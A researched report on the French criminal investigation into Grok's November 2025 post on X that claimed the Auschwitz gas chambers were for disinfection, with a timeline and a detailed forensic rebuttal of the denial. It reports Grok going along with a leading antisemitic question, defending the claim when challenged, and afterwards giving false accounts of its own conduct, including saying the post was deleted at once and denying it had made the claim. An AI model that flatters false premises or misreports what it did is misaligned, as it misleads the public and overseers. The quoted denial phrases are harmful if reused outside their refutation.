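# The French criminal investigation of Grok's post denying the Auschwitz gas chambers

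## Grok, X and the case in outline

On 17 November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in a French-language post on the social network X that the gas chambers at the Auschwitz death camp were built for disinfection and not for mass killing. This false claim is a familiar form of Holocaust denial, which French law punishes as disputing a crime against humanity. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over other matters, and they added the post to that investigation two days later. In May 2026 they handed the whole case to investigating judges, who lead the inquiry in serious or complex criminal cases in France. Disputing a crime against humanity is one of the nine suspected offences before the judges.

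A prosecution for Holocaust denial normally starts with a person who wrote a book, gave a speech or typed a comment. In this case, Grok generated the text in answer to a user's question, and it appeared on X, which belonged to the same group of companies as Grok's developer. The French authorities therefore have to find out how the text was produced, and then whether any person or company is criminally liable for it.

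### How Grok answers in public

Grok is a chatbot, a program that writes answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Its developer, xAI, has built it into X, formerly Twitter. People can use it in two different ways.

One way to use Grok is in a private chat, either in its own app or in a panel on X. Only the user sees the answer, so a wrong answer misinforms only that person unless they copy it elsewhere.

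The other way is through Grok's own account on X. A user replies to someone else's post and tags Grok by including the account's name, @grok, along with a question, such as whether the post is true, who the man in it is or what the background is. The system takes in the question and the post above it, generates an answer and publishes it as a further reply in the same thread. The answer is then a public post like any other. People who never asked Grok a question see it as they scroll through the thread, and they can repost it, quote it or link to it. X shows a running count of its views.

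Grok wrote the post of 17 November after being tagged. According to The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, it was replying to a request for comment beneath a post about a French neo-Nazi. Heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok* reports that the Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum then drew attention to the reply. It was still online on the evening of 19 November and had a million views, according to Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, a report by the news agency AFP. Some of those views must have come from the outcry, and viewing the reply doesn't mean believing it, but far more people saw it than if Grok had written the same words to one user in a private chat.

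In the papers for its stock-market listing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that real-time access to what people write on X improves Grok's "truth-seeking capabilities". SpaceX was describing its own product and cited no test in that passage to support the claim. It also reported that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features as of 31 March 2026. That count dates from four months after the post and does not separate public replies from private chats, so it gives only a sense of scale.

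### The companies behind Grok and X

Musk's companies X, xAI and SpaceX were combined through two acquisitions. xAI acquired X Holdings Corp., the owner of the social network, effective 28 March 2025. SpaceX, the rocket company, then acquired X.AI Holdings Corp., the parent of both the AI business and the network, effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing with the US stock-market regulator, gives both dates and describes the deals as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that the same owner controlled both sides.

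On the day of the post, X.AI Holdings Corp. owned both xAI, which developed Grok, and X Corp., which ran the network where Grok's reply appeared. SpaceX had not yet bought the group. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), published the week of the takeover, also describes the holding company as the owner of both the AI start-up and the network, and reports that it carried billions of dollars in debt.

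In its statement of 7 May 2026, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked the judges to place X.AI Holdings Corp., X Corp. and xAI under formal investigation. A suspect is given this status when a judge finds serious or consistent evidence against them, and it is not a conviction. The list follows the corporate structure of November 2025 and omits SpaceX, which owned all three companies by the time of the statement. SpaceX has since acquired outside shareholders with an interest in the outcome. It listed on 12 June 2026 in an offering that raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

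The prosecutors made the same request for two people, Musk and Linda Yaccarino. Yaccarino was chief executive of X from May 2023 to July 2025, according to Borowski's *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts?*, so she had left about four months before Grok published the post. Her presence in the case is easier to understand given the older suspicions about X's algorithm, which reached prosecutors in January 2025, while she was still in charge. The statement of May 2026 lists the offences and the suspects without matching them, so prosecutors do not necessarily hold every suspect responsible for the post.

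The shared ownership also makes this an unusual case for the law of online platforms. Much of that law is based on the assumption, usually correct, that a social network has no connection to whoever writes a post on it. In November 2025, however, the same parent company owned both the network and the chatbot's developer, and the same man controlled both.

### Auschwitz and its denial

Auschwitz-Birkenau was a camp complex that Nazi Germany built and ran in occupied Poland during the Second World War. It was both a concentration camp, where the SS held prisoners and forced them to work, and a death camp, where the SS murdered Jews brought by train from across Europe. More than one million people died there, most of them Jews. In all, Nazi Germany murdered six million European Jews. Both figures come from an AFP report carried by Justice Info. Some of the camp's victims died of hunger, disease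 or shooting, but the SS killed most of them in gas chambers.

The SS murdered people in the gas chambers with gas from Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide. The camp also used Zyklon B for its commercial purpose, killing lice, which spread typhus. Staff did this in separate delousing rooms, where they treated clothing. The post wrongly attributes this use to the gas chambers.

Holocaust denial is the false claim that the Nazi genocide of the Jews did not happen or is greatly exaggerated. The French word is *négationnisme*. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) put that word in brackets after the legal name of the offence when it listed its suspicions on 3 February 2026. Many deniers concede that the camps existed and that Jews died in them, but dispute one central fact, such as the number of the dead or the use of gas.

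Grok's claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection amounts to Holocaust denial, even though the post never uses the words "the Holocaust did not happen". It belongs with other attacks on the gas chambers because it implies that there was no mass gassing at the place where the Nazis murdered more Jews than anywhere else. A reader who knew nothing of this history might take the sentence about ventilation and typhus for a technical point. Newsday, in an Associated Press report, called the wording "language long associated with Holocaust denial", and The JC compared it with remarks by David Irving, a British writer and Holocaust denier.

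The definition concerns what a text claims, so it covers the post whether a person or a program wrote it. Whether anyone committed a crime through the post is a separate question that depends on how French law defines the offence.

### The case in dates

The investigation that took in the post is older than the post and began with a different subject. On 12 January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) received two reports, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior public official, about the suspected use of X's algorithm for foreign interference. On 9 July 2025 prosecutors assigned the inquiry to the gendarmerie, the French police force with military status. This is why some accounts have the investigation starting in January 2025 and others in July. The main dates since the post are these:

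- 17 November 2025: Grok publishes the post in reply to a user on X. Grok's account later posts that the reply was wrong and that it has been deleted.

- 19 November 2025: Paris prosecutors announce that they have added the post to the investigation of X, and tell AFP that they will analyse how the AI works. Some summaries date this step only as "by March 2026", but OECD's *French Authorities Investigate Grok AI for Holocaust Denial Content on X* lists reports of it in Le Monde, Franceinfo and other French media from 19 November 2025.

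- 3 February 2026: Investigators search X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. It is the day after SpaceX's purchase of X.AI Holdings took effect. Prosecutors summon Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews in April and publish a list of seven suspected offences, with disputing a crime against humanity among them. The list also covers sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. Prosecutors had taken up complaints about Grok's deepfakes a month earlier, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*.

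- 20 April 2026: Musk does not come to the interview. Prosecutors state that they "noted the absence of those summoned", without naming anyone, as Turki (2026), in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, reported. Yaccarino did not attend either, according to Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*. Prosecutors had made clear that the investigation would go on regardless.

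- 6 May 2026: Prosecutors open a judicial investigation, the stage of a French case that investigating judges lead, and announce it on 7 May. The list of suspected offences has grown to nine. The entry for Holocaust denial now carries the added words "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". If the suspects ignore a summons from the judges, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains.

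- 28 August 2026, the latest documented position: Noude reports that Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, calls for Musk's formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September. Her section had run the case until May, and the call repeats what prosecutors asked for then. It suggests that the judges had not yet placed Musk under formal investigation when she wrote. The decision is theirs, and Brousse speaks from the prosecution's side.

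## What Grok wrote, and how it was corrected and deleted

### The question and the reply

The exchange took place in a thread beneath a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier and neo-Nazi militant, according to *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien for Euronews's fact-checking unit. The JC mentions only that the post was *about* a neo-Nazi. Who wrote the post could matter, because Grok's input includes the post as well as the question. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien do not report the post's content.

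Several users in the thread were asking Grok about discredited claims that Holocaust deniers make. According to the accompanying Euronews video, *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*, the question that produced the post came from an account that spreads antisemitic claims and praises Hitler. The user asked whether the Nazis had originally built the gas chambers as disinfection facilities to fight infectious disease. Both the article and the video paraphrase the question, so it isn't clear how leading its wording was, but it already contained the false claim, so Grok only needed to agree with it.

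Grok agreed, writing that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria "do indeed show" facilities of that kind, in The JC's translation. The SS burned the bodies of the dead in the crematoria, and some of these buildings also contained gas chambers, so a claim about what the buildings were for is also a claim about the gas chambers.

The French Human Rights League (LDH) and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme quoted the central passage of Grok's post in French in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X*, their joint statement announcing a criminal complaint. Grok described the installations as "conçues pour la désinfection au Zyklon B contre le typhus" (designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus) and said their ventilation suited that use "plutôt qu'à des exécutions massives" (rather than mass executions). It called the cyanide residues at the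 site "infimes" (minute) and "compatibles avec une décontamination mais pas avec des gazages homicides répétés" (compatible with decontamination but not with repeated homicidal gassings).

The claim about the buildings is false. According to the Auschwitz Museum, the camp's own construction department listed every disinfection chamber for its superiors in Berlin in July 1943, and none was in a crematorium. The post nevertheless reads like a summary of technical findings. In The JC's fuller translation, the sentence on cyanide ends by crediting "controversial independent analyses", for which Grok gave no title or author. Although the sentence calls the analyses controversial, it treats them as having shown the point.

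Grok then claimed that the accepted history of the gas chambers is a "narrative" that persists because of "laws suppressing questioning", one-sided education and a "cultural taboo", in The JC's translation. Engadget's *Authorities probe Holocaust denial responses from X's Grok* gives the same phrases.

These last sentences make it difficult to read the post as an innocent mistake. Answering a question about the gas chambers with facts about the camp's delousing rooms would explain the first sentence, but not why Grok went on to deny "repeated homicidal gassings" and attribute the accepted history to censorship and schooling.

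The French wording is the safest guide to what Grok wrote, because several news reports paraphrased the post loosely and some got it wrong. The JC's own summary says Grok alleged that the chambers were used to disinfect dead bodies. Worldcrunch, in a translated French commentary, puts the words "disinfect Jews against typhus" in quotation marks. Neither idea is in the passages that LDH and The JC quote. heise online reports that Grok explicitly denied that the mass murder happened, which the quoted passages imply but do not state.

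### Further replies

At least one user challenged the post, and Grok defended it. According to Worldcrunch, Grok replied that the US Constitution protects freedom of expression and allows people to examine historical narratives critically without prior censorship. It also objected to the word "denialism", arguing that applying it to questions based on evidence stifles debate. Worldcrunch does not say when Grok wrote this reply, but reports that its correction came later, after a public outcry.

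The appeal to American law was irrelevant to a French reader asking whether the statement was true. It also repeated the post's theme, that suppression is the obstacle to honest discussion. When a user objected, Grok produced further arguments on the same side, so the denial was not confined to one answer.

There is less evidence for another set of replies. Adamson's *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (2025), an Associated Press report that The Independent published on 21 November, mentions that Grok's French-language posts also "listed Jewish public figures", but does not give the names or the question Grok was answering. Adamson's *France to probe Elon Musk's Grok after it said Holocaust gas chambers* (2025), a version of the same report that Fortune dated about half an hour later, omits the phrase without explanation. The agency may have doubted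 the detail or simply shortened the sentence, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Three days on X

Grok published the post on a Monday. A few days earlier, it had spread false claims about the terrorist attacks of 13 November 2015, which killed people at the Bataclan concert hall and elsewhere in Paris. LDH traced those claims to the far right.

On Wednesday 19 November the Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum, which posts on X as the Auschwitz Memorial, answered Grok publicly. It pointed out that denying the Holocaust breaks X's rules. As evidence for the gas chambers, it cited SS documents, testimony from survivors and other witnesses, and photographs taken by the camp resistance. In response to the claim about ventilation, it explained that the SS used these systems to clear the gas quickly after each killing. It called denial an assault on the victims' memory and a slap in the face to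 prisoners who had risked their lives to get the truth out.

The Memorial also published a screenshot of the post, according to Engadget, so deleting the post later could not remove the text from view. The museum and the chatbot then exchanged replies on X, heise online reports. The museum had addressed its reminder to Grok, but X enforces the network's rules. The post stayed up for hours at least after prosecutors and journalists had noticed it.

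The post was online for at least 43 hours. Grok published it no later than 17 November, Paris time, and it was still up when AFP checked at 1800 GMT (7 p.m. in Paris) on 19 November, according to the AFP report carried by Justice Info. AFP gives only one reading of the view counter, so there is no way to tell how many of the million views came before the Memorial's warning.

### Grok's later statements

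After the outcry, Grok's account published several statements about the post or about the Holocaust in general. They do not agree with one another.

| Statement | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| In German, to a different user: the claim was "false", came from a "glitch" and was "immediately deleted and corrected" | "The next day" | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien |
| The reality of the Holocaust is "indisputable", and Grok rejects denial "outright" | After the Memorial's post of 19 November | The JC |
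| The earlier reply was wrong and is no longer online; the gas chambers killed more than a million people | By 21 November | Adamson |
| Grok never made the claim | No date given | Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien |

The German reply's claim that the post was deleted immediately is wrong whichever day the reply dates from. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien mention the reply after describing the exchange of 17 November, so "the next day" most naturally means the 18th. In that case, Grok's account posted the reply at least 19 hours before AFP found the original post still online. If they meant a later day, the post may already have been deleted, but only after being up for most of two days.

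The claim to have "corrected" the post is hardly better, because the correction was in German, answering another user's separate prompt, and someone who had read the French reply had no particular reason to see it. The German reply also gave "unfiltered training data" as the cause of the error. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's explanations of its own output are unreliable.

Grok's statement that the Holocaust is indisputable is true, and it is the most informative of the four about the history. Grok cited Nazi records, the accounts of survivors and perpetrators, and what Allied soldiers found when they liberated the camps. It also cited forensic evidence, including "Zyklon B residues in gas chamber ruins". In the post days earlier, Grok had used the same cyanide residues as evidence against the killings.

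The JC calls this statement an apology, but the words it quotes neither apologise nor mention the French post. They condemn denial as if it were something other people do. The German reply has a similar line: "Holocaust-denying posts exist on X, but I reject them and prioritise facts". Someone who read only these sentences would not learn that Grok had written such a post itself. The statement may have appeared while the post was still online, since the Memorial's message and AFP's check both date from 19 November.

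Grok falsely denied ever making the claim. The Memorial's screenshot is evidence that it did, but screenshots can be faked. AFP's report is stronger evidence because the agency described the post as live on X and gave its view count. Grok also contradicted its denial elsewhere by acknowledging the reply and calling it wrong. The post's deletion also shows that it had existed.

On Friday 21 November, four days after the post, the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz and got answers that appeared historically accurate. Adamson does not give the wording or number of the questions. The answers do not show that xAI had changed anything since the post, because a journalist's test question may differ a good deal from a leading question in a Holocaust denier's thread.

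### Who deleted the post, and when

The deletion is well supported, since The JC, Engadget and heise online all report it as fact without relying on Grok's output. The exact time is less certain. The JC and Engadget both write that the post was online for three days. A full three days would put the deletion on 20 November, but if the three days are the 17th, 18th and 19th, it could have happened late on the evening of the 19th, after AFP's check. The two reports may not be independent, since Engadget draws on The Guardian's coverage in the same passage.

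None of these reports names the person or company that removed the post. xAI could have deleted it from the chatbot's account, or X could have taken it down as the network's operator, and either company could have acted through a person or an automated system. Grok's phrase "immediately deleted" doesn't identify who deleted the post, and a chatbot's reply would be poor evidence of that anyway. Five months later, Turki could still cite only Grok's statement on the deletion.

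The missing details of who deleted the post and when could be important to the investigation. Removal by X under its own rules would be moderation by a network, whereas removal by xAI would be a developer withdrawing what its own product had written. The time of deletion would also help to show how long each company left the post up after learning of it. Investigators should be able to settle both questions from X's internal records, if they can obtain them. The Paris prosecutor's office did not mention the deletion in its statement of 7 May 2026.

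Neither the coverage from the following days nor Turki's report of April 2026 includes an explanation of the post from X or xAI. X added no clarification to Grok's follow-up posts, according to Adamson. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, and Engadget noted that X had not replied to the Guardian. By the following spring, Musk was calling the investigation "politically motivated" and the company was denying any wrongdoing. Both were responding to the prosecutors, and neither explained why Grok wrote the post. Prosecutors had described the April interviews, which Musk missed, as a chance for X's executives to give their position on the facts and set out any planned compliance measures.

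The silence contrasts with what happened after Grok's earlier antisemitic output. In May 2025, Grok gave the figure of six million murdered Jews, then added that it was sceptical of the number. A later post attributed this to a programming error and an unauthorised change. It is unclear whether this explanation came from the chatbot or the company, since Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien attribute it to a post by Grok, while the Euronews video attributes it to Musk. The company's role was clearer in July, after Grok praised Hitler. xAI removed posts and, according to a statement, acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Engadget reports that the team behind the chatbot also apologised for its "horrific behavior".

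The changes xAI made in July did not prevent the post of 17 November. After the July episode, Musk wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He was discussing other posts and has not publicly applied that explanation to this one, though it would fit a chatbot that agrees with a leading question from an account that praises Hitler.

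## The claims in the post and the evidence against them

The false story that the Auschwitz gas chambers were disinfection rooms began with the SS, who told it to the victims. Rudolf Höss, the camp's commandant, said after the war that the SS tried to make people believe they were going to be deloused. Pery Broad, an SS man in the camp's Political Department, wrote that the SS told arriving Jews they would be disinfected, then bolted the door and emptied tins of Zyklon B through holes in the roof.

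Holocaust deniers later made technical arguments for the story, relying mainly on a 1988 report by Fred Leuchter, an American who advised prisons on execution equipment. Grok's sentence about cyanide closely follows Leuchter's discredited conclusion.

Gray (2000), a judge of the English High Court, reviewed the statements by Höss and Broad, among other evidence, in the libel case *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited, Deborah E. Lipstadt*. David Irving, the writer with whom The JC compared the post, had sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher for calling him a Holocaust denier. Gray had to go through the evidence on Auschwitz category by category, so his judgment is a detailed public record of that evidence, including its weak points.

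### The buildings

According to the museum's account in Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, the camp had delousing rooms in the laundry, storage and hospital areas and in "Kanada", as prisoners called the stores of the victims' belongings. These rooms were simple structures, designed only to treat clothes.

A delousing room needed only a closed space for clothes, whereas the buildings where the SS killed people had undressing rooms, gas chambers with openings for Zyklon B, ventilation and large cremation ovens. In the largest buildings, a lift took the bodies up to the ovens.

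The SS distinguished between disinfection rooms and gas chambers in their records. Their inventory of disinfection rooms, dated 30 July 1943, leaves out the gas chambers. By then the SS had been gassing people in the new crematoria at Birkenau for months, so a complete list would have included those rooms if their purpose had been disinfection.

The plans of the crematoria, which Grok's post cited as support, are evidence against it. They survive because the SS, before leaving in January 1945, destroyed the archive of the commandant's office but forgot the one in the construction office 300 yards away. None of the construction office's drawings of the Birkenau crematoria labels a room as a gas chamber, whether for clothes or for people. Robert Jan van Pelt, an architectural historian who gave expert evidence for Lipstadt, worked out what the rooms were for from changes that the SS architects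 made.

The most telling design changes concern Crematorium II at Birkenau, which originally had a slide for tipping corpses into its underground morgues. In late 1942 the architects replaced the slide with a staircase and moved the entrance to the street side. Living people could walk down the new stairs, but carrying a stretcher down them would have been very awkward. On a drawing dated 19 December 1942, the head of the drawing office changed the door of one morgue so that it opened outwards. According to Van Pelt, this was because bodies pressed against the inside would have blocked a door that opened inwards.

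The plans of Crematoria IV and V show windows of 30 by 40 centimetres above eye level. Other construction papers include an order for gas-tight windows of the same size. Shlomo Dragon, a prisoner in the Sonderkommando, which the SS forced to work in the crematoria, saw SS men put Zyklon B in through such windows.

The construction office's letters and minutes are also evidence of the gas chambers. In January 1943 the office's head, Karl Bischoff, referred to a "gassing cellar", and that month a camp doctor asked for an undressing room. On 31 March 1943 Bischoff pressed for delivery of a gas-tight door with a spyhole of 8-millimetre glass. The minutes of an August 1942 meeting mention "bath-houses for special actions", with quotation marks in the original. Fritz Ertl, an architect in the office, later testified that Bischoff had told him never to refer to gassing. Some papers for Zyklon B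 shipments use similar cover names, such as "material for the resettlement of Jews".

The evidence does not fit either of the innocent explanations Irving offered in court. He argued that the SS used the cellar to fumigate objects or corpses, but he could not explain why that would require an undressing room, and Gray saw little use for a spyhole in such a room. He also argued that the SS were converting the building into an air-raid shelter, but the SS barracks were about a mile and a half away, the room could have held only a fraction of the prisoners, and the drawings contain no reference to a shelter.

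The post was also wrong to claim that the ventilation suited disinfection rather than mass killing. The chemist Richard Green worked through the numbers in a court report of 2001. The gas chamber of Crematorium II measured 30 by 7 by 2.4 metres, a volume of 504 cubic metres. Historians differ on whether its fans moved 8,000 or 4,800 cubic metres of air an hour, which would replace the air about 16 or 9.5 times an hour. As Green (2001), in *Report of Richard J. Green, PhD*, explains, the concentration of gas then falls exponentially:

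C(t) = C₀ · e^(−nt)

Here C₀ is the concentration when the fans start, n is the number of air changes per hour and t is the time in hours. Green assumed 9.94 air changes an hour and a starting concentration of 1,670 parts per million (ppm), several times the level that kills quickly. The concentration would fall to 319 ppm after ten minutes, 61 ppm after twenty and 12 ppm after thirty. The Sonderkommando had gas masks, but they could therefore have entered within half an hour even without them.

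Green was answering Germar Rudolf, a German chemist and Holocaust denier who argued that the fans were too weak for a gas chamber. Green's calculation refutes that argument. Rudolf also claimed that wartime manuals recommended about 70 air changes an hour for professional delousing chambers. If he was right about the manuals, the ventilation fell far short of the standard for disinfection, which contradicts Grok's claim that it was designed for that purpose.

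### Why the walls differ

The post also falsely argued that the traces of cyanide in the walls are too small to have come from repeated killings. This is wrong because people and lice differ in how much gas it takes to kill them and how long they take to die.

Zyklon B consisted of an absorbent material soaked in hydrogen cyanide. When someone opened the tin, the cyanide evaporated into the room. Humans are very sensitive to it. Green cites a DuPont safety manual, which describes 300 ppm as rapidly fatal and 100 to 200 ppm as fatal within half an hour to an hour.

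Lice survive much higher concentrations of hydrogen cyanide than people do. According to figures collected by the historian Jean-Claude Pressac and reproduced by PHDN, a French website that documents and rebuts Holocaust denial, 0.3 grams per cubic metre of air is immediately deadly to a person. The recommended treatment for lice is 5 grams per cubic metre for two hours, about 17 times that concentration. Gray's judgment gives a ratio of 22.

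The exposure times differ even more. At the post-war trials, witnesses described victims dying within minutes. Markiewicz, Gubala and Labedz (1994), in *A Study of the Cyanide Compounds Content In The Walls*, put the length of a gassing at 20 minutes and the delousing of each batch of clothes at about 24 hours or longer. Green adds that the SS gassed people at intervals, while delousing was much more frequent.

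The SS used more than the minimum needed to kill, but estimates of the concentration vary widely. Markiewicz and colleagues put it at no more than about 0.1 per cent of the air. Pressac put it at 1 per cent, or 12 grams per cubic metre, which would be stronger than the recommended dose for lice. Even on his figure, the longer exposure in the delousing rooms can explain the difference between the walls, though concentration cannot. Twenty minutes at 12 grams per cubic metre gives an exposure of 4 gram-hours per cubic metre, while two hours at 5 grams gives 10, and the camp's delousing rooms ran for far longer than two hours.

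The wall affects what happens to the cyanide next. Most of the cyanide that enters plaster or mortar escapes as gas or washes out with water, but some reacts with the material and stays. One possible product is Prussian blue, a very durable pigment made of iron and cyanide. It is probably the cause of the blue stains on the walls of some delousing rooms at Auschwitz.

The pigment forms only under particular conditions, so the lack of similar stains in the gas chambers does not prove Holocaust deniers' claim that nobody died there. According to the foreword to the Kraków study on PHDN, the pigment was unlikely to form in the killing chambers because exposures were short, the rooms were frequently washed with water, and the victims' breath produced a great deal of carbon dioxide. Green points out that not every delousing room has blue walls either. The gas was used in those rooms too, so a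 missing stain does not prove that a room was never exposed to it.

After the killing stopped, the SS blew up the Birkenau crematoria, leaving the broken walls open to the weather, while the delousing buildings kept their roofs. Markiewicz and colleagues estimated that at least 35 metres of rain had rinsed the ruins over some 45 years. A chemist should therefore expect low cyanide readings from these walls, even if the rooms were once full of gas.

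### Leuchter's samples

Leuchter ignored nearly all of this. Ernst Zündel, a publisher on trial in Toronto over a pamphlet that denied the Holocaust, hired him to show that there had been no gas chambers. Leuchter had no formal professional qualification. PHDN cites a 1991 Washington Post article whose headline said he had admitted he was not an engineer.

In February 1988 Leuchter spent five days in Poland, where he visited the Auschwitz-Birkenau and Majdanek camps. He chipped 30 samples from the gas chambers and their ruins at Auschwitz without permission. He took one more sample from a delousing room at Birkenau for comparison. Alpha Analytical, a commercial laboratory in Massachusetts, measured the cyanide in the samples.

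The Leuchter Report listed cyanide in 14 of the 30 samples, at 1.1 to 7.9 milligrams per kilogram, and 1,060 milligrams per kilogram in the sample from the delousing room. Leuchter concluded that the buildings could not have been gas chambers and that the small amounts came from an ordinary fumigation. Grok drew the same false contrast between "decontamination" and "repeated homicidal gassings".

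The conclusion depended on Leuchter's mistaken assumption that killing people takes more cyanide (around 3,200 ppm or higher) than killing lice. People die at a small fraction of that concentration. Because of this mistake, he expected the walls of the gas chambers to contain more cyanide than those of the delousing room. The same mistake undermined his claims that the chambers needed stronger fans, that the gas would have poisoned the sewers and that the SS would have needed elaborate safety measures.

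Leuchter's sampling was also poor. The laboratory's manager, Dr Roth, later explained that cyanide reacts only with the surface of a wall and reaches no deeper than a tenth of the width of a human hair. Leuchter had sent pieces between the size of a thumb and a fist, which the laboratory broke up with a hammer. If a hair is a tenth of a millimetre thick, crushing a piece three centimetres deep mixes the affected layer with about 3,000 times as much clean material. Roth considered the results effectively meaningless. Dilution can't explain the whole difference between these samples and Leuchter's comparison sample, because that sample also came as a lump. Gray treated the mistake about concentration as the more serious fault.

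Leuchter was wrong about the buildings too. He wrote that they had no ventilation and no sealed doors, although surviving documents record both. He also claimed that the nearby ovens would have set off an explosion. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Zyklon B*, hydrogen cyanide can explode only at concentrations of about 56,000 ppm or more, nearly 200 times the level that kills a person within minutes.

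Irving published Leuchter's report in Britain with an approving foreword, and testified that it had convinced him there were no gas chambers. Under cross-examination in 2000, he agreed that the report was fundamentally flawed. Leuchter and Rudolf produced the best-known reports of the kind Grok called "controversial independent analyses". Neither was a disinterested expert. Leuchter was working for the defence in Zündel's trial. In a passage Green quotes, Rudolf admitted inventing experts with different qualifications because German courts kept rejecting his side's witnesses.

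### The Kraków study

In 1945, long before Leuchter arrived, a forensic laboratory in Kraków detected cyanide on zinc covers from the ventilation system of the gas chambers at Auschwitz and in 25.5 kilograms of human hair from the camp.

The city's Institute of Forensic Research tested for cyanide again in 1990, when two of its staff took samples. Seven of ten samples from a delousing room contained cyanide, but only one of ten from the gas chambers did, and it came from Crematorium II (UPI, 1990). The test was too limited to settle much, because the samples were few and the ruins were badly weathered.

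Markiewicz and colleagues, who worked at the institute, then planned a larger study with the help of two specialists from the museum. They looked for places sheltered from rain, and sampled the upper parts of the chambers where they could, because hydrogen cyanide is lighter than air. They chipped or scraped off only one or two grams for each sample. Another group at the institute measured every sample three times, using a method that could detect as little as three to four micrograms of cyanide per kilogram.

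The researchers took control samples from living quarters, which had probably been fumigated only once, during an epidemic in 1942. They took other samples from clothing-disinfection facilities, all five crematoria and the cellars of Block 11, where the SS first gassed prisoners with Zyklon B in 1941. In the table below, a sample is counted as positive only if cyanide was detected in all three measurements.

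| Place | Positive samples | Cyanide, micrograms per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Living quarters (controls) | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Block 11 cellars | 2 of 3 | 0–28 |
| Crematorium I | 4 of 7 | 0–292 |
| Crematorium II | 6 of 7 | 0–640 |
| Crematorium III | 7 of 7 | 8–68 |
| Crematorium IV | 4 of 5 | 0–500 |
| Crematorium V | 6 of 7 | 0–248 |
| Clothing disinfection | 10 of 16 | 0–900 |

The controls refute Leuchter and Grok's explanation that fumigation left the cyanide in the gas chambers. If one ordinary fumigation had done so, the living quarters should contain some cyanide too, but they contain none. The dates also rule the explanation out, because the camp carried out its big fumigation in mid-1942 and the first Birkenau crematorium did not go into use until 15 March 1943.

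The readings also vary greatly within a single room. In Crematorium II, one sample had 640 micrograms and another had none. Stable compounds evidently formed only in patches, so a few samples can easily miss them. Crematorium II had the highest average of the gas chambers, and of the ruins, its walls were the best protected from rain by fallen concrete.

Markiewicz and colleagues tested these effects in the laboratory. They exposed building materials to concentrated hydrogen cyanide for two days and found that wet old mortar held 2,700 micrograms of cyanide per kilogram, while new brick held between 4 and 52. A month later the materials had lost 56 per cent of their cyanide on average. In a second series, which added carbon dioxide to imitate the victims' breath, the average loss was 73 per cent. Running a litre of water over each of two small pieces of plaster removed 82.5 and 90.7 per cent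 of their cyanide.

The Kraków researchers deliberately left Prussian blue out of their measurements because they doubted that the gas had produced the blue stains. They mentioned a suggestion that the blue was paint. Green, who also opposes Holocaust denial, thinks the stains probably did come from the gas. Deniers object that leaving out Prussian blue hides the difference between the delousing rooms and the gas chambers. The choice can't have created cyanide where there was none, but it does mean that the Kraków figures are not directly comparable with Leuchter's much larger ones.

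The study is good evidence that the gas chambers had far more contact with hydrogen cyanide than one fumigation would explain. Residues can't show how often the SS used a room or how many people died in it, so historians rely on documents and witnesses for both.

### Evidence older than the laws

Grok's last claim was that the history of the gas chambers survives because laws prevent people from questioning it. France made Holocaust denial an offence only in 1990, but most of the evidence for the gas chambers was public by the end of the 1940s, and some dates from when they were still in use.

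In April 1944, two Slovak Jews who had escaped from Auschwitz described the killings there in detail in *Report by Alfred Wetzler and Rudolf Vrba, Two Escapees from Auschwitz* (Wetzler and Vrba, 1944). They wanted to warn the Jews of Hungary, most of whom did not believe them. After the Swiss press published their account, foreign pressure helped make Hungary's regent stop the deportations in early July. By then the authorities had deported about 440,000 people, most of them to Auschwitz.

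Some prisoners wrote in secret inside the camp. Salmen Gradowski, a member of the Sonderkommando, buried a notebook and a letter dated 6 September 1944 in an aluminium can, so that a record would survive if the SS destroyed everything else. He died after a failed uprising the following month, and the can was dug up after the camp was liberated. Henryk Tauber, another member of the Sonderkommando, described the gas chamber and ovens of Crematorium II to Polish investigators soon after the war. His account closely matches the SS blueprints.

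Some of the perpetrators' evidence is just as early. Johann Paul Kremer, an SS doctor, compared one "special action" to Dante's inferno in the diary he kept at Auschwitz in 1942. He later admitted taking part in gassings. Höss described the gassing process to his Allied interrogators in 1946. Hans Stark, a former SS man, told a Frankfurt court in the 1960s that he had sometimes poured in the Zyklon B himself.

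Some early estimates of the Auschwitz death toll were too high. A Soviet commission announced in May 1945 that more than four million people had died there, and Höss spoke of two and a half million killed by gassing and burning. Historians' research has since replaced these figures with a total of somewhat over one million. Such a large correction contradicts Grok's claim that the law and a taboo prevent this kind of research.

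### Irving v Lipstadt

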